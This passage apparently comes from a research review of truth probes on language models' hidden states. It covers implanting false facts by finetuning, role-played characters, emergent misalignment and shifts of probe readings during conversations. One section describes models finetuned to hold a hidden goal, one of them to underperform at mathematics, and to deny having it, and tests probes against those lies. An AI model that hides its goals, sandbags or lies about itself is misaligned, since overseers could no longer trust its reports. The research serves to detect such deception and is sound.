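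The finetuned models kept most of their implanted facts in all three tests, with the egregious ones as the main exception. The prompted models often dropped theirs. For example, Kansas voters rejected an amendment in August 2022 that would have removed abortion protections from the state constitution, but the implanted version had it passing by 52% to 48%. When told to answer from its real beliefs, the finetuned model repeated the false result and margin. The prompted model replied that voters had defeated the amendment, and corrected the amendment's name.

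The debate results were less clear. In the published examples, the opponent mostly attacked the story's coherence, for instance by asking how such a narrow win could have had such immediate legal effects. The finetuned model conceded that the situation was complex but never that the amendment had failed. By its last reply, the prompted model had apologized and called its account "problematic", but it did not give the real result either. Graders could reasonably disagree about whether that reply was a retraction.

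Supplying the truth was more effective than arguing. When a simulated web search returned a full description of what had really happened, the finetuned models gave up their implanted facts much more often. This fits Tran's finding that models fix their errors mainly when the user supplies the correct answer. For most kinds of fact, though, a search result that supported the false version moved the unmodified model about as far toward that version, so the finding doesn't show that the models recognized the truth.

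Slocum and colleagues found that lengthening a model's reasoning did not consistently weaken its belief in implanted facts, whichever method they used. They implanted six facts in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering, and had it think for up to about 1,200 tokens, with instructions to look for contradictions. It changed its position while reasoning in at most 10% of cases. In the cake example, it noted that 350°F was common advice but settled on 450°F. Lee, by contrast, found that longer replies helped models correct their own wrong answers to exam questions. The results may differ because a model can often work out an exam answer again from other knowledge, whereas training on 40,000 consistent documents changes much of what it would use to check a baking temperature.

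Even a finetuned model did not always treat its implanted fact as true. The model trained on inverse cube gravity used that law to solve physics problems, but correctly identified it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. Whether this model "believes" the law depends on which task we consider.

### Standard and adversarial probes

Slocum and colleagues then applied two kinds of probe to the models' hidden states. The standard probes were logistic regressions at layer 35 of Llama 3.3 70B. After implanting the fact, the researchers trained these probes on true and false answers to general knowledge questions and checked that they also worked on simple statements from Marks and Tegmark's data.

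They then gave the probes two statements about each implanted fact. An implant counted as successful only if the probe misclassified both. In the cake example, it had to classify 450°F as true and 350°F as false. Prompting and finetuning both had high success rates for all but the most egregious facts. The models' states therefore supported the new claim and counted against the old one.

When a false fact was set by prompting, the standard probe indicated that the model represented it as true, but one instruction to answer from its real beliefs often brought back the original answer. If a prompted model reaffirmed the false claim after a mild challenge, the case would count as conviction in the four-way table of replies and readings. That would be misleading, since the model could still give the correct answer on request.

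A likely explanation is that the standard probe picks up what the conversation presents as true. A convincing system prompt presents the false fact as true, and the instruction to doubt it presents it as doubtful. Slocum and colleagues can't confirm this because they applied the probes to separate multiple-choice questions rather than the debates. During a debate, the probe's reading might have switched back by the time the prompted model gave up its claim, in which case the probe and the reply would have agreed throughout.

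Adversarial probes are a harder test than standard probes, which are trained only on ordinary true and false statements and then tested on the implanted facts. An adversarial probe is also trained on implanted facts, with the false ones labelled false, so its training looks for any direction in the model's activations that would identify them as false.

A standard probe and an adversarial probe can score the same implanted falsehoods differently. Suppose each hidden state has two numbers, with ordinary true statements at (1, 0), ordinary false ones at (−1, 0) and implanted falsehoods at (1, −2). A standard probe can separate the ordinary statements using only the first number, so with w = (1, 0) it gives implanted falsehoods a score of 1, the same as true statements. An adversarial probe can use w = (1, 1), which still gives ordinary true statements 1 and ordinary false ones −1, but also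 gives implanted falsehoods −1.

For this test the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and also used 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained each probe on 59 of the 60 facts and tested it on the one left out, so it couldn't memorize the fact it was tested on. They included true implants so that a probe could not succeed by detecting that a fact came from synthetic documents.

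The adversarial probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods. They missed the most plausible ones that came from finetuning, including all the facts dated after the end of the training data and three of the five dated before it. These misses show that a direction learned from 59 other subjects at one layer did not carry over to the sixtieth. That is a narrower result than the claim by Slocum and colleagues that these facts are linearly indiscriminable from genuine knowledge, which means that no direction separates them from true statements. The misses on later events are also unsurprising, because the model had never learned anything that made those claims false and a probe had no earlier knowledge to find. The three earlier events are better evidence that finetuning can overwrite what a model knew without leaving a general mark of falsehood.

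A probe may separate an implanted fact from true ones for reasons other than the model disbelieving it, as Slocum and colleagues point out. In the two-number example, the second number could equally represent falsehood or surprise. To see what one of their adversarial probes detected, they compared it with features found by a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks hidden states into parts people can often interpret. Some of the features concerned false statements, such as conspiracy theories, while others concerned hypothetical scenarios or whether something was normal or unusual. The synthetic documents contained far more words of surprise than ordinary web text, so the probe may partly have detected the style of the training documents.

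Slocum and colleagues write in their introduction that the internal representations of prompted facts show that the model "knows" they are false. Only the adversarial probes could support this, since the standard probes suggested the opposite, and the same caution about separability applies. The better evidence that prompted models kept the original knowledge comes from their behaviour. They gave the correct answer when told to disregard what they had been taught.

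### Training a model to pretend

A model might also fail to believe a claim because it treats the claim as part of a performance. Slocum and colleagues tested this by heading every synthetic training document with a notice that it was fake and meant to make language models believe something false. The notice weakened the model's belief in the egregious facts but had little or no effect on its belief in the others, although the model could easily recognize the documents as untrustworthy when asked about them.

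In another version, Slocum and colleagues trained the model on conversations with a system prompt stating that the facts were false and instructing the model to pretend they were true. When they removed this prompt for the tests, the model no longer asserted the implanted facts. The replies it was trained on supported the same false claims as before, so training a model to repeat a claim evidently isn't enough to implant it. They suggest that the training changed something like a role the model could play, without changing its ordinary answers. They did not look for such a role inside the model.

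*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* examined the internal representations of Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B as they played 15 historical characters, such as Charles Darwin and Marie Curie. For each character, the researchers wrote 120 false statements that the character would have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" for Darwin. As a control, they wrote 120 false statements on similar topics that the character would have rejected. Because both sets are false, a truth probe should score them alike unless the role affects what the model represents as true.

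They induced the characters in four ways. The first was a system prompt describing the person and the limits of their knowledge. The second put up to 32 biographical questions and answers before the conversation, without naming the person. The third finetuned the model on 300 replies in character. The fourth, Open Character Training, trained the model to prefer replies that fitted a written account of the character's worldview, then trained it on the character's descriptions of themselves.

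All four methods produced a gap between the two kinds of false statement, calculated as the change in probe score for statements the character believed minus the change for statements the character rejected. On Llama, the gap was 0.86 with a system prompt and 0.93 after finetuning on replies. Probe scores are not capped at 1, and the gap does not mean that the model came to represent Darwin's errors as true. In an example from an earlier layer, the system prompt lowered the scores of the believed statements by 0.91 and those of the rejected ones by 1.88. The role lowered the scores of every kind of statement, but it lowered those of the character's own beliefs the least.

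To measure the shift towards truth, the researchers scaled the readings so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. Finetuning on replies raised the character's false beliefs by only 0.05, to 0.43, while statements that were true both then and now stood at 0.86. After this finetuning, the model answered 98% of questions about its identity in character.

### Reaffirming a character's beliefs

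The researchers then tested whether the models would stand by such claims. They wrote a false claim into the model's turn, as if the model had just made it, and replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." They used a separate question to test whether the model would reason from the claim. They compared the characters with a model finetuned on bad medical advice. This was a case of emergent misalignment, in which finetuning on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model misbehave on unrelated subjects. The table shows the results for Llama 3.3 70B.

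| Training | Shift of false claims towards "true" | Stood by the claim | Reasoned from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finetuning on replies in character | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The rows are not strictly comparable. The first two rows concern the characters' beliefs, and the middle figure for the probe seems to be measured relative to the control statements. In the last row, the probe figure covers only claims that deny historical atrocities or praise those responsible, while the other two figures cover 13 categories of false claim.

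After ordinary finetuning on replies, the model usually retracted a false claim when challenged, often while staying in character. It stood by 65% of the claims that were true both in Darwin's time and now, so it was not simply giving in to every challenge. The probe results are consistent with this behaviour. The model asserted Darwin's errors fluently, but its hidden states moved only slightly towards treating them as true, and it dropped most of them after one question.

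The agreement also held, more weakly, for individual statements. Across 1,800 of the characters' false beliefs, the model stood by about 7% of those whose probe score was one standard deviation below the average and about 27% of those one standard deviation above it. The correlation was only 0.21, but this is one of the few results where a truth probe helps predict whether a model will reaffirm a false claim. Tran's probe scores could not predict which errors a model would keep after being given the correct answer. Some of the correlation might arise because more plausible errors both score higher and are easier to defend. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using how far training had moved each score, and the correlation fell only to 0.15.

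In models with emergent misalignment, by contrast, claims such as Holocaust denial moved well towards the "true" end of the probe's scale in all three model families tested. The shift did not depend on refitting the probe to the finetuned model, and was larger with the original model's probe (0.48 against 0.29 for denials of atrocities in Llama). Training on the same number of character replies produced smaller shifts in Llama and far less willingness to defend false claims.

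The researchers conclude that role-play selects a character while emergent misalignment partly reshapes a worldview. Their results on control statements make the conclusion about emergent misalignment less certain. The misaligned models also often defended plain factual errors, such as "Paris is the capital city of Germany", even though the probe still classified these claims as false and its readings for them barely changed (+0.01 in Llama). The experiments on models' own errors rarely found this divergence between the probe reading and the answer a model reaffirms.

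These cases don't clearly show a model that "knows better". The probe was applied to each statement alone, outside the conversation in which the model defended it, and Tran's results show that asserting a claim can change the claim's probe reading. When challenged, the misaligned Llama model stood by 35% of *true* claims but 56% of false ones. Training on bad advice may have given it a general tendency to end up with the wrong answer. That would explain why it defended errors about capital cities, but not why the probe readings changed most for historical atrocities.

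Character training can also change both what a model says and its internal truth signals. After Open Character Training, Llama denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model, and its probe readings fell for truths that the character's era had rejected. The probe evidence is weaker here than for emergent misalignment, because the drop appeared only with refitted probes.

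### A separate signal for what the character would endorse

If the models represented Darwin's errors as false, they must have had another way to tell which errors Darwin would have made. The researchers trained a second probe to separate the false statements that characters believed from those they rejected, and it was 95.2% accurate. Its direction was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth probe's (cosine −0.003). The truth probe gave the two groups similar scores, −1.10 and −0.97, far below the +0.41 it gave to statements that were true both then and now.

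As with Miao and Ungar's two probes, the right angle alone is weak evidence, and the similar truth scores are more informative. Together, the two results suggest that a model can represent what a character would endorse without representing it as true. Some of the 95.2% may reflect how the statements were written. The researchers asked Claude for superseded theories and common misconceptions for one set, and for a mixture that included invented historical claims for the other, so the sets may differ in ways other than whether Darwin would have agreed.

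The results also help explain why prompted facts looked true to the standard probes in Slocum and colleagues' study. Both studies used system prompts with Llama 3.3 70B, but Slocum and colleagues' prompt tried to convince the model of a particular fact, while the role-play prompt asked it to speak as someone else. The role-play prompt moved the truth readings of the character's beliefs much less. The studies also placed the statements in different parts of the conversation, but the role-play results changed little when rescored using the other placement. A model's hidden states may therefore depend on whether its instructions present a claim as information or as part of a role, even if its replies are equally confident.

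### When the same denial is a lie for only one model

To call a reaffirmation insincere, researchers need to know what the model believed when it made the claim. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, give three criteria for this, each of which they count as sufficient:

- *Contextual evidence*: the conversation contains clear evidence for a statement, such as a search result that reports it.
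- *Neutral elicitation*: the model asserts the statement with high probability when nothing pushes it either way, and contradicts it when the researchers add some pressure or incentive.
- *Training-instilled belief*: the model performs well on training text that it could not have learned to predict without internalizing the statement.

They call a reply a knowing falsehood if it asserts something that, by these criteria, the model believes to be false. The definition depends on the model's belief and not on the facts, so a knowing falsehood can happen to be true. It also leaves out motive, so knowing falsehoods are easier to test for than deception. These working rules for labelling data don't settle the philosophical question of what a belief is.

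Most of the errors Tran studied do not meet the second criterion for a knowing falsehood. The models gave the same wrong answers in a fresh chat, so nothing suggests that they would have answered differently without the challenge. When a model abandons a correct answer under pressure, the wrong answer it gives instead would usually meet the criterion, provided that the model reliably returns to the correct one when the pressure is gone.

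Hollinsworth and colleagues built such cases from multiple-choice exam questions. They kept only questions for which the model chose the same letter in all ten attempts, then added a hint that pushed it towards another letter. For each question, they collected both answers that followed the hint and answers that did not. They then asked "Would you have given the same answer without the answer key?" and wrote the reply into the model's turn, once as "Yes" and once as "No". They used the difference between the probe's scores for the two replies, which cancels out anything in the conversation that would raise or lower both scores.

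"Yes" is false if the model followed the hint and true otherwise. The probe was a small neural network that read six layers across all the tokens of the last question and reply. It was trained on other conversations, mostly ones in which the text itself showed that a statement was false. In Qwen3.5 models with at least 9 billion parameters, it distinguished true from false "Yes" answers almost perfectly.

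Hollinsworth and colleagues compared the model's output probabilities for the two possible replies to the follow-up question. This measure, which is similar to P(True), was also nearly perfect for these larger models. The probe was clearly better only on some of the smaller ones. So for most of the models, anyone could get the information by asking the follow-up question and comparing the probabilities of the replies.

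The follow-up question also limits what the test can show about when the model gave way. The probe reads the hidden states only after the model has been asked to compare its answer with what it would otherwise have answered. Yang and Jia found that models often fail to use knowledge that would reveal their errors until they are prompted to retrieve it. The models in this test may have registered the conflict only when asked about it.

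Another test used models that researchers had finetuned to pursue a hidden goal and to deny having it. Two of these models, both based on Qwen3.6-27B, denied having the same goal, but only one of them had it, so only its denials were lies. With the models' reasoning removed, the two sets of transcripts had the same structure, so a reader could not have told the lies from the honest denials by the text alone. The probe separated them with an AUROC of 0.995.

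This comparison alone can't show whether the probe detected the lie or some other difference between two models with different weights. Hollinsworth and colleagues also compared each of eight models' false denials of its actual goal with its honest denials of goals it did not have, so that the weights stayed the same and only the goal in question changed. The probe's AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the models, and 0.81 and 0.83 for two others. The models' output probabilities after "Did you respond truthfully?" again did about as well as the probe, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against 0.908.

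The eighth model shows how hard the third criterion is to apply. Its training had given it the hidden goal of doing badly on mathematics, but the probe separated its false denials from its honest ones with an AUROC of only 0.63. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the model may not have believed it had the goal when they asked, rather than that the probe failed, because the AUROC rose to 0.93 once the conversation included an example of the behaviour. Their explanation is plausible, and it fits Slocum and colleagues' finding that models can learn to produce replies without believing them. But it relies on the probe to determine what the model believed, and these experiments are useful because training is supposed to establish that independently of the probe.

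## Whether a probe reading keeps its meaning during a conversation

A probe's readings before and after a challenge are comparable only if the probe measures the same property both times. Even with its weights frozen, the probe may measure a different property after the challenge, because the hidden states then come from a different context.

Suppose each hidden state consists of two numbers, and in short prompts the first is positive for true answers and negative for false ones. A probe trained on short prompts will rely on the first number. If the model encodes truth in the second number during a long conversation, the probe's scores will stop separating true answers from false ones, even though the hidden state still contains that information. Alternatively, the first number may have tracked the answer the model was most likely to give, which in short prompts is usually the true one. The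 probe will then score a false answer as true when the conversation makes that answer the most likely one.

A rise in the score for "Sydney" after "Are you sure?" could come from any of these changes. To tell them apart, researchers have to test the probe inside conversations, on questions whose answers they know.

### Opposite day

The most direct test is *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, by Lampinen and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B and used yes/no questions, half of which had "yes" as the factual answer. Some questions were generic, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" Others were about the topic of a particular conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (qualia are subjective conscious experiences).

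For each question, the researchers wrote both answers into the model's turn, one at a time, and took the hidden state at the word "Yes" or "No". They trained a logistic regression on 90% of the generic questions, with no conversation before them, to separate factual answers from non-factual ones. They then measured how well it separated the two answers to other questions:

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)].

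Here φ is the probe's score before the sigmoid, a⁺ is the factual answer to question q, a⁻ is the false answer, and the sum runs over the questions in a set. Suppose the factual answer to one question scores +2 and the false one −1.5, giving a margin of 3.5. If later in the conversation the factual answer scores −0.5 and the false one +1, the margin is −1.5, and the probe now ranks the false answer as more factual.

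A very short conversation produced such a reversal. The user announced that it was opposite day and asked for the opposite of every real answer. Two scripted examples followed, including a reply that the Earth is larger than the sun. The margin on unseen science questions shrank after the announcement and became negative after the examples. A direction trained to separate ethical from unethical answers reversed in the same way. Gemma's own accuracy on general factual questions fell from 99.0% to 11.8%.

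The probe had apparently learned to identify the answer that was right for the situation, which was the factual answer only in ordinary situations. Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day versions of the generic questions to the training data. The retrained probe had to find a direction that kept factual answers on the same side whether or not the model was supposed to invert its answers. They used this more robust probe for the rest of their main tests.

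### Conversations that reverse the reading

The researchers then gave Gemma two longer conversations. One was part of a published exchange about whether a language model is conscious. In the other, a model described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. Gemma had written neither, but the researchers replayed both as if it had and tested the probe after each turn.

The margin for generic questions stayed roughly the same in both conversations, but the margin for questions about the topic under discussion became negative, even with the retrained probe. The accuracy of Gemma's answers also fell, from 86.4% to 36.4% on the consciousness questions and from 77.8% to zero on the chakra questions, though it was still 95.0% on general facts after either conversation. The chakra result is the clearer of the two, because it is open to dispute whether "no" is the factual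 answer to a question about qualia.

The probe reading and the model's answers changed together in the chakra conversation, so someone who looked only at the end would have found no divergence between them. They would have seen the model assert a falsehood and the probe score it as true, which counts as conviction in the four-way table of replies and readings. They would have had to compare the end of the conversation with the start to see that the reading had reversed.

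The researchers found a similar reversal when Gemma wrote its own replies instead of being given scripted ones. They kept the user's side of the consciousness conversation the same except where Gemma's replies required changes. The reversal was somewhat weaker in Gemma 3 12B, and the 4B model showed little change, perhaps because it makes less use of context. Qwen3 14B showed the reversal in the opposite-day test, but its accuracy on the consciousness questions was 52.2% without any conversation, so the researchers had no reliable baseline for the longer tests.

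They also tried contrast-consistent search. This method finds a direction without truth labels by requiring the probabilities of a statement and its negation to add up to one. They kept only the 70 of 100 runs that classified generic questions well in an empty context. After a conversation, many of these runs did worse than chance even on generic questions, so this method was less stable than the supervised probe.

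The effect of steering could also change during a conversation. Lampinen and colleagues fitted a new direction, at the position just before the answer, that predicted whether the model would say "yes". Adding this direction in an empty context pushed the model towards "yes" on the chakra questions, but adding it after the chakra conversation pushed the model towards "no". On the consciousness questions, the effect was similar before and after the conversation, so a successful check in one long conversation doesn't guarantee the same effect in another. Because this direction came from a different position in the text than the main probe's, the test can't show that the main probe's direction causes the model's answers.

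### A new belief, a role or an expected answer

The simplest interpretation of a reversed margin is that the model has come to believe the false claim. The model may instead be playing a role, with hidden states that represent what is true from that role's point of view. Or the probe may only be tracking the answer the conversation leads the model to expect, and not truth from any point of view.

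Two results make a lasting change of belief unlikely. In one script, two copies of a language model argued about whether they were conscious, and the margin swung back and forth as Gemma took each side. In another test, the researchers added a final exchange to the chakra conversation. The user said that the model was being evaluated and asked it to review its answers, and the model's scripted reply criticized them. The margin moved a long way back towards the factual answers but did not become positive again.

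Stories changed the readings much less than conversations did. The readings hardly changed after a story about a civilization inside the sun. They changed somewhat more after a story about a conscious language model with the same name as the model being tested, but still much less than after the consciousness conversation. Lampinen and colleagues favour the role-play interpretation for these reasons. That interpretation also fits the study of historical characters, in which Darwin's errors stayed on the false side of the probe's scale while the model spoke as Darwin.

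The expected-answer explanation is harder to exclude. By the end of the chakra conversation, Gemma got every question on the topic wrong, so the false answer was also the expected one. The retrained probe provides some evidence against this, because it could separate facts from falsehoods with the opposite-day prompt, when Gemma's answers were also mostly reversed. But the researchers had trained the probe on that prompt, and a long conversation may change the model's expectations in ways the training did not cover.

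### Evidence, irrelevant text and instructions to lie

A probe reading can change with context and still be correct. If a user supplies good evidence that Canberra is Australia's capital, a truth probe should give "Sydney" a lower score afterwards. But the score may also change in response to text that provides no evidence.

*Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) measured both effects in Llama 2 and OLMo models. The researchers gave the models a claim, either alone or after a premise that supported or contradicted it. In one example, the question was whether New York's shortest period of daylight comes in December or June, and the premises were that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December is a winter month there. They also replaced the premises with unrelated ones or random characters.

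Relevant premises changed the scores of probes trained without any premises. A logistic regression probe on Llama-2-7B gave science claims an average score of 0.50 alone, 0.78 after a supporting premise and 0.24 after a contradicting one. The researchers calculated the error from irrelevant text by dividing the change it caused by the change the real premise caused. If a real premise raises a score from 0.5 to 0.8 and random characters raise it from 0.5 to 0.65, the error is 0.15/0.3, or 0.5.

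For the same probe, the average error was 1.04 with random characters and 0.90 with unrelated premises, so irrelevant text moved the score about as much as relevant text. Training the probe on claims with premises reduced these errors to 0.52 and 0.58, respectively. The averages ignore the direction of each change, so irrelevant text may have raised some scores and lowered others without shifting the overall average much. That would still be a serious problem when interpreting the score of a single reaffirmed claim. "Are you sure?" also contains no evidence about the claim, and it may change a probe's score just as random characters do.

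Schouten and colleagues also found that an instruction-tuned version of OLMo was more sensitive in its later layers to whether a premise was presented as correct or incorrect. They suggest that instruction tuning makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true, even when those assertions conflict with its own assessment. If so, a model's first answer could support its second simply by being in the conversation.

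They also found some causal evidence that statements influence each other. In Llama-2-13B, they moved the hidden states of accepted premises towards "false" along a probe's direction. The scores of claims that followed from those premises fell by at most about ten percentage points, and the scores of claims that contradicted them rose. This suggests that the model uses at least part of what these directions capture when it makes inferences from context.

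An instruction to lie changes the answer a model is supposed to give but not the facts. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) asked models to label statements "True" or "False" under three prompts: one that told the model to be honest, a neutral one, and one that told it to be deceptive and assess the statement incorrectly. On simple affirmative statements, Llama-3.1-8B was 97.1% accurate under the honest prompt and 10.3% accurate under the deceptive one. Mistral-7B mostly ignored the instruction to deceive and was still 92.2% accurate, so Long and colleagues make too strong a claim when they say that all the models readily followed it.

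The researchers trained linear probes on the hidden state just before the answer, and the probes predicted the instructed answer well under all three prompts. They conclude that the model preserves the facts and reverses its answer in later layers. The probe results don't establish this, because the researchers trained a separate probe for each prompt to predict the model's output rather than the truth. When a model lies nearly every time, a probe that predicts the output "True" also predicts that the statement is false. A better test would apply a probe trained on the honest prompt to the deceptive prompt without retraining it. If its scores still followed the facts, that would support the researchers' conclusion.

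Long and colleagues also compared the features that sparse autoencoders found in the hidden states. In Llama, the deceptive prompt changed these features sharply around layers 10 to 15, while the honest and neutral prompts gave similar results. Some of the change may come from words such as "dishonest" and "deceptive" in the prompt. The change shows that the instruction affected the model's processing, but the model may still represent the facts in the same way.

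### Unfamiliar wording and realistic errors

The conversations above change the text around a claim. Truth probes can also fail when the claim itself looks different from their training examples, as it often does when a model writes its own answers.

Haller and colleagues tested ten models from four families on true and false statements that they had altered by adding typos or stray punctuation, translating them into French and Spanish, or changing their word order to resemble Yoda's speech in *Star Wars*. They measured how unfamiliar the altered text was by its perplexity, which is higher when the tokens are harder for a model to predict. Probes became worse at separating true statements from false ones as perplexity rose. Translation also made the probes worse, although it didn't measurably raise perplexity.

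The probes were both trained and tested on the altered text, so the results suggest that the truth information itself became harder to extract. A probe trained only on the original text might fail just because the information had moved to another direction. Probe performance fell about as much on questions that Llama 3.1 8B had answered correctly in their original form as it did on the full set, so a correct answer did not mean that the underlying representation was robust.

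Negation did little harm when the nonlinear probe was trained on negated statements, which it separated into true and false about as well as the originals. Haller and colleagues therefore attribute the failures that Levinstein and Herrmann found to the trained probes rather than to the models' representations. P(True) deteriorated faster than either kind of probe on simple statements in Llama 3.1 8B, so it was not a safe alternative. However, deliberate typos and Yoda's word order are artificial tests, and a polite challenge in ordinary English may be much less disruptive.

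Probes can also be less accurate on model-written errors. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues, 2025) first reproduced Azaria and Mitchell's results closely. Many of the original false statements were easy to reject, such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion", so the study replaced them with falsehoods to which each model assigned about the same probability as the truth. On Llama-2-7B at layer 16, probes trained on the original data averaged 74% accuracy on the new statements, compared with 83% on the original ones. This moderate drop suggests that the probes had learned more than implausibility.

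They then used answers the models had written themselves. They asked each TriviaQA question ten times, had GPT-4o mini grade the answers, and kept the questions that the model answered correctly about half the time. They trained probes on these answers from all but one of the trivia sources and tested them on the remaining source. The probes were only 56% to 59% accurate on average at any layer of either model, and adjusting the threshold did not help much.

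Servedio and colleagues conclude that these probes are inadequate for checking a model's own output. They tested two older models, and their result depends heavily on their choice of questions. A model that gets a question right about half the time may have almost no preference between the correct answer and its alternatives, so there may be little for a probe to find. Tran's probes did better on unseen TriviaQA answers, but many of those answers were to questions that a model consistently got right or wrong. Reaffirmed errors probably include both kinds of question, and a single accuracy figure for a probe won't show how well it works on each.

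### How far the labels move the boundary

Even with the same model and hidden states, how a probe classifies a claim can depend on the examples used to train it. *Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) tested this with statements that are neither true nor false in the real world. Some concerned well-known fiction, such as the location of Bikini Bottom. Others, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates", were synthetic and used names the models should never have seen.

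One study trained a linear probe in each of 16 open models to separate true statements from all others. It then retrained the probe with one group of the other statements labelled true, and counted how many true statements the new probe no longer classified as true. A similar test without probes put 100 fictional or synthetic statements in a prompt and asked the model whether a real statement was true.

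Dies and colleagues report the losses as a share of all true statements, with maxima of 32.7% for probes and 36.3% for prompts. The table instead divides their counts by the number of truths the probe or model had accepted at the start:

| Change | City locations | Medical uses | Word definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, synthetic labelled true | 2.3% | 5.8% | 46.8% |
| Probe, fiction labelled true | 0.4% | 0.8% | 5.9% |
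| Probe, random vectors labelled true | 2.0% | 1.2% | 3.8% |
| Prompt with synthetic statements | 59.2% | 65.7% | 52.9% |
| Prompt with fictional statements | 42.6% | 59.6% | 45.5% |

They conclude that unfamiliar content makes truth judgments less stable. The losses were always larger with synthetic statements than with fiction. For cities, however, random vectors disturbed the probe nearly as much as synthetic statements did, so that result may have little to do with meaning. The figure for word definitions may also be large partly because that dataset contained more synthetic statements than true ones.

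The probe and prompt results concern different kinds of stability. Retraining a probe leaves the model's hidden states unchanged, so the losses show only that the probe's boundary depends on the labels. The prompts changed what the model processed, but there was no comparison with 100 ordinary, unrelated statements, so some of the losses might have come from placing any long list before the question. Word definitions were by far the least stable domain for probes and the most stable for synthetic prompts, so a stable probe boundary did not predict stable answers.

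### Reading likely answers

In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) offer a general reason why truth probes might work on some questions and reverse on others. They argue that these probes detect how likely a model is to give an answer. All the ways of writing an answer form its "basin", and their total probability is its "mass". For example, if a model can give an answer only as "Canberra", with probability 0.4, or "It's Canberra", with probability 0.2, the answer's mass is 0.6. According to the hypothesis, answers with more mass score higher along a direction that different questions share.

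Language models usually assign higher probability to correct answers, so truth and likelihood are hard to separate in ordinary data. To separate them, Yu and colleagues trained one set of correctness probes on questions where the model strongly favoured the correct answer and another on questions where it strongly favoured a wrong one. The correctness labels were accurate in both cases. They then had both sets of probes choose answers to the same new questions and compared them with a baseline that chose answers by the average log probability of their tokens. In all twelve combinations of model and question set, the first set of probes did better than the baseline and the second did worse.

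In another test, the probes trained only on pairs of wrong answers, learning to identify which one the model considered more likely. On a set of difficult school science questions, they chose the correct answer 70% to 83% of the time, depending on the model, while the baseline chose it 50% to 65% of the time. Since the probes had never seen a correct answer in training, this shows that a probe can be good at picking correct answers without having learned to detect correctness.

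Steering showed a similar dependence. In Gemma 3 4B, the researchers built a vector from the difference between correct and wrong answers. Adding it favoured whichever answer the model already preferred, even when that answer was wrong.

These results are a strong reason not to assume that a probe measures what its label suggests, but they don't show that models have no representation of truth apart from likely answers. Training tends to fit a probe to whichever signal best separates the examples, and answer mass was an especially strong signal in these examples. The experiments also mostly used fixed lists of possible answers, a limitation Yu and colleagues acknowledge.

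Marks and Tegmark used negated statements to separate truth from likely wording, but this only partly addresses the hypothesis that a probe tracks what the model is likely to say. A model may find a sentence unlikely and still be likely to answer "true" when asked about it, so the probe could be tracking that answer. The opposite-day result is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis, because the retrained probe continued to favour factual answers when the model was much more likely to give false ones.

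If a probe measures answer mass, as the hypothesis holds, and repeating an answer in the conversation makes it more likely, then reaffirmation should raise the probe's score whether or not the answer is true. Tran's results for Qwen2.5-7B fit this prediction, but the scores fell for Mistral-7B and Phi-4. Answer mass therefore can't be the whole explanation unless those two models somehow became less likely to give the answers they repeated. It would still help explain the poor results on questions that models answered correctly half the time, where right and wrong answers had similar total mass.

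### Controls for a before-and-after comparison

Researchers can't verify directly that a probe has kept its meaning, but they can rule out several other causes of a changed score.

Researchers should test the probe only on questions it has never seen. Otherwise, overfitting can look like an effect of the challenge, as Tran's results on training questions showed. All versions of a question should also be kept together in either the training data or the test data, so that the probe can't benefit from recognizing the subject.

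Tran and Lee both used shuffled labels, which show how large an effect the procedure can produce by chance. If scores from probes fitted to shuffled labels change as much after a challenge as scores from the real probe, the change is not evidence about truth. This control can prevent false findings such as Lee's withdrawn similarity score.

Researchers should choose the layer, like the probe's weights, using only the training questions in each round of cross-validation, then measure the change on the questions left out. If a model has 40 layers and they instead report the one that changes most after a challenge, that change may be due to chance. Lampinen and colleagues considered the target conversations when choosing a layer, but they did so to give the probe its best chance of staying accurate, and the reversals also appeared across most of the later layers.

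Researchers can ask unrelated questions after a challenge to distinguish a general change in the probe's readings from one specific to the topic. After asking "Are you sure?" about the capital of Australia, for example, they could ask whether sound travels through a vacuum and use the probe to score the answers. If the probe becomes less accurate on that question too, the challenge has affected more than the model's representation of Canberra and Sydney. In the chakra experiment, the turn in which the model criticized its earlier answers reduced the probe's margin on generic questions, although the model still answered 94.8% of them correctly.

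Finally, researchers should score both possible answers at each point, because both scores can shift together without changing the model's relative preference along the probe's direction. For example, if "Sydney" rises from −1 to 0 after a challenge and "Canberra" rises from 2 to 3, Canberra still leads by 3. In the consciousness conversation, the scores of factual and false answers both tended to move towards "non-factual", in addition to the reversal between them.

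Researchers can combine the last two controls by comparing changes in margin. Suppose the margin for Canberra over Sydney falls from 3.5 to 1.5 after the challenge, while the average margin for unrelated questions that nobody challenged falls from 4 to 3. Only one point of the two-point fall for Canberra may then be specific to the disputed claim, because the unrelated questions also fell by one point.

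## What would justify calling a probe reading the model's belief

A probe can pass all of these controls and still not measure what the model believes. Whether it measures belief also depends on how the model uses the information the probe detects, and on what counts as a belief.

### Properties that coincide with truth

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probes for LLaMA 30B, an open model from Meta. When they tested the probes on negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", five of six did worse than guessing. New probes trained on the original versions of the test statements and on 550 negated statements about companies also did poorly. Herrmann and Levinstein later reported in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) that accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% once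 negations were included.

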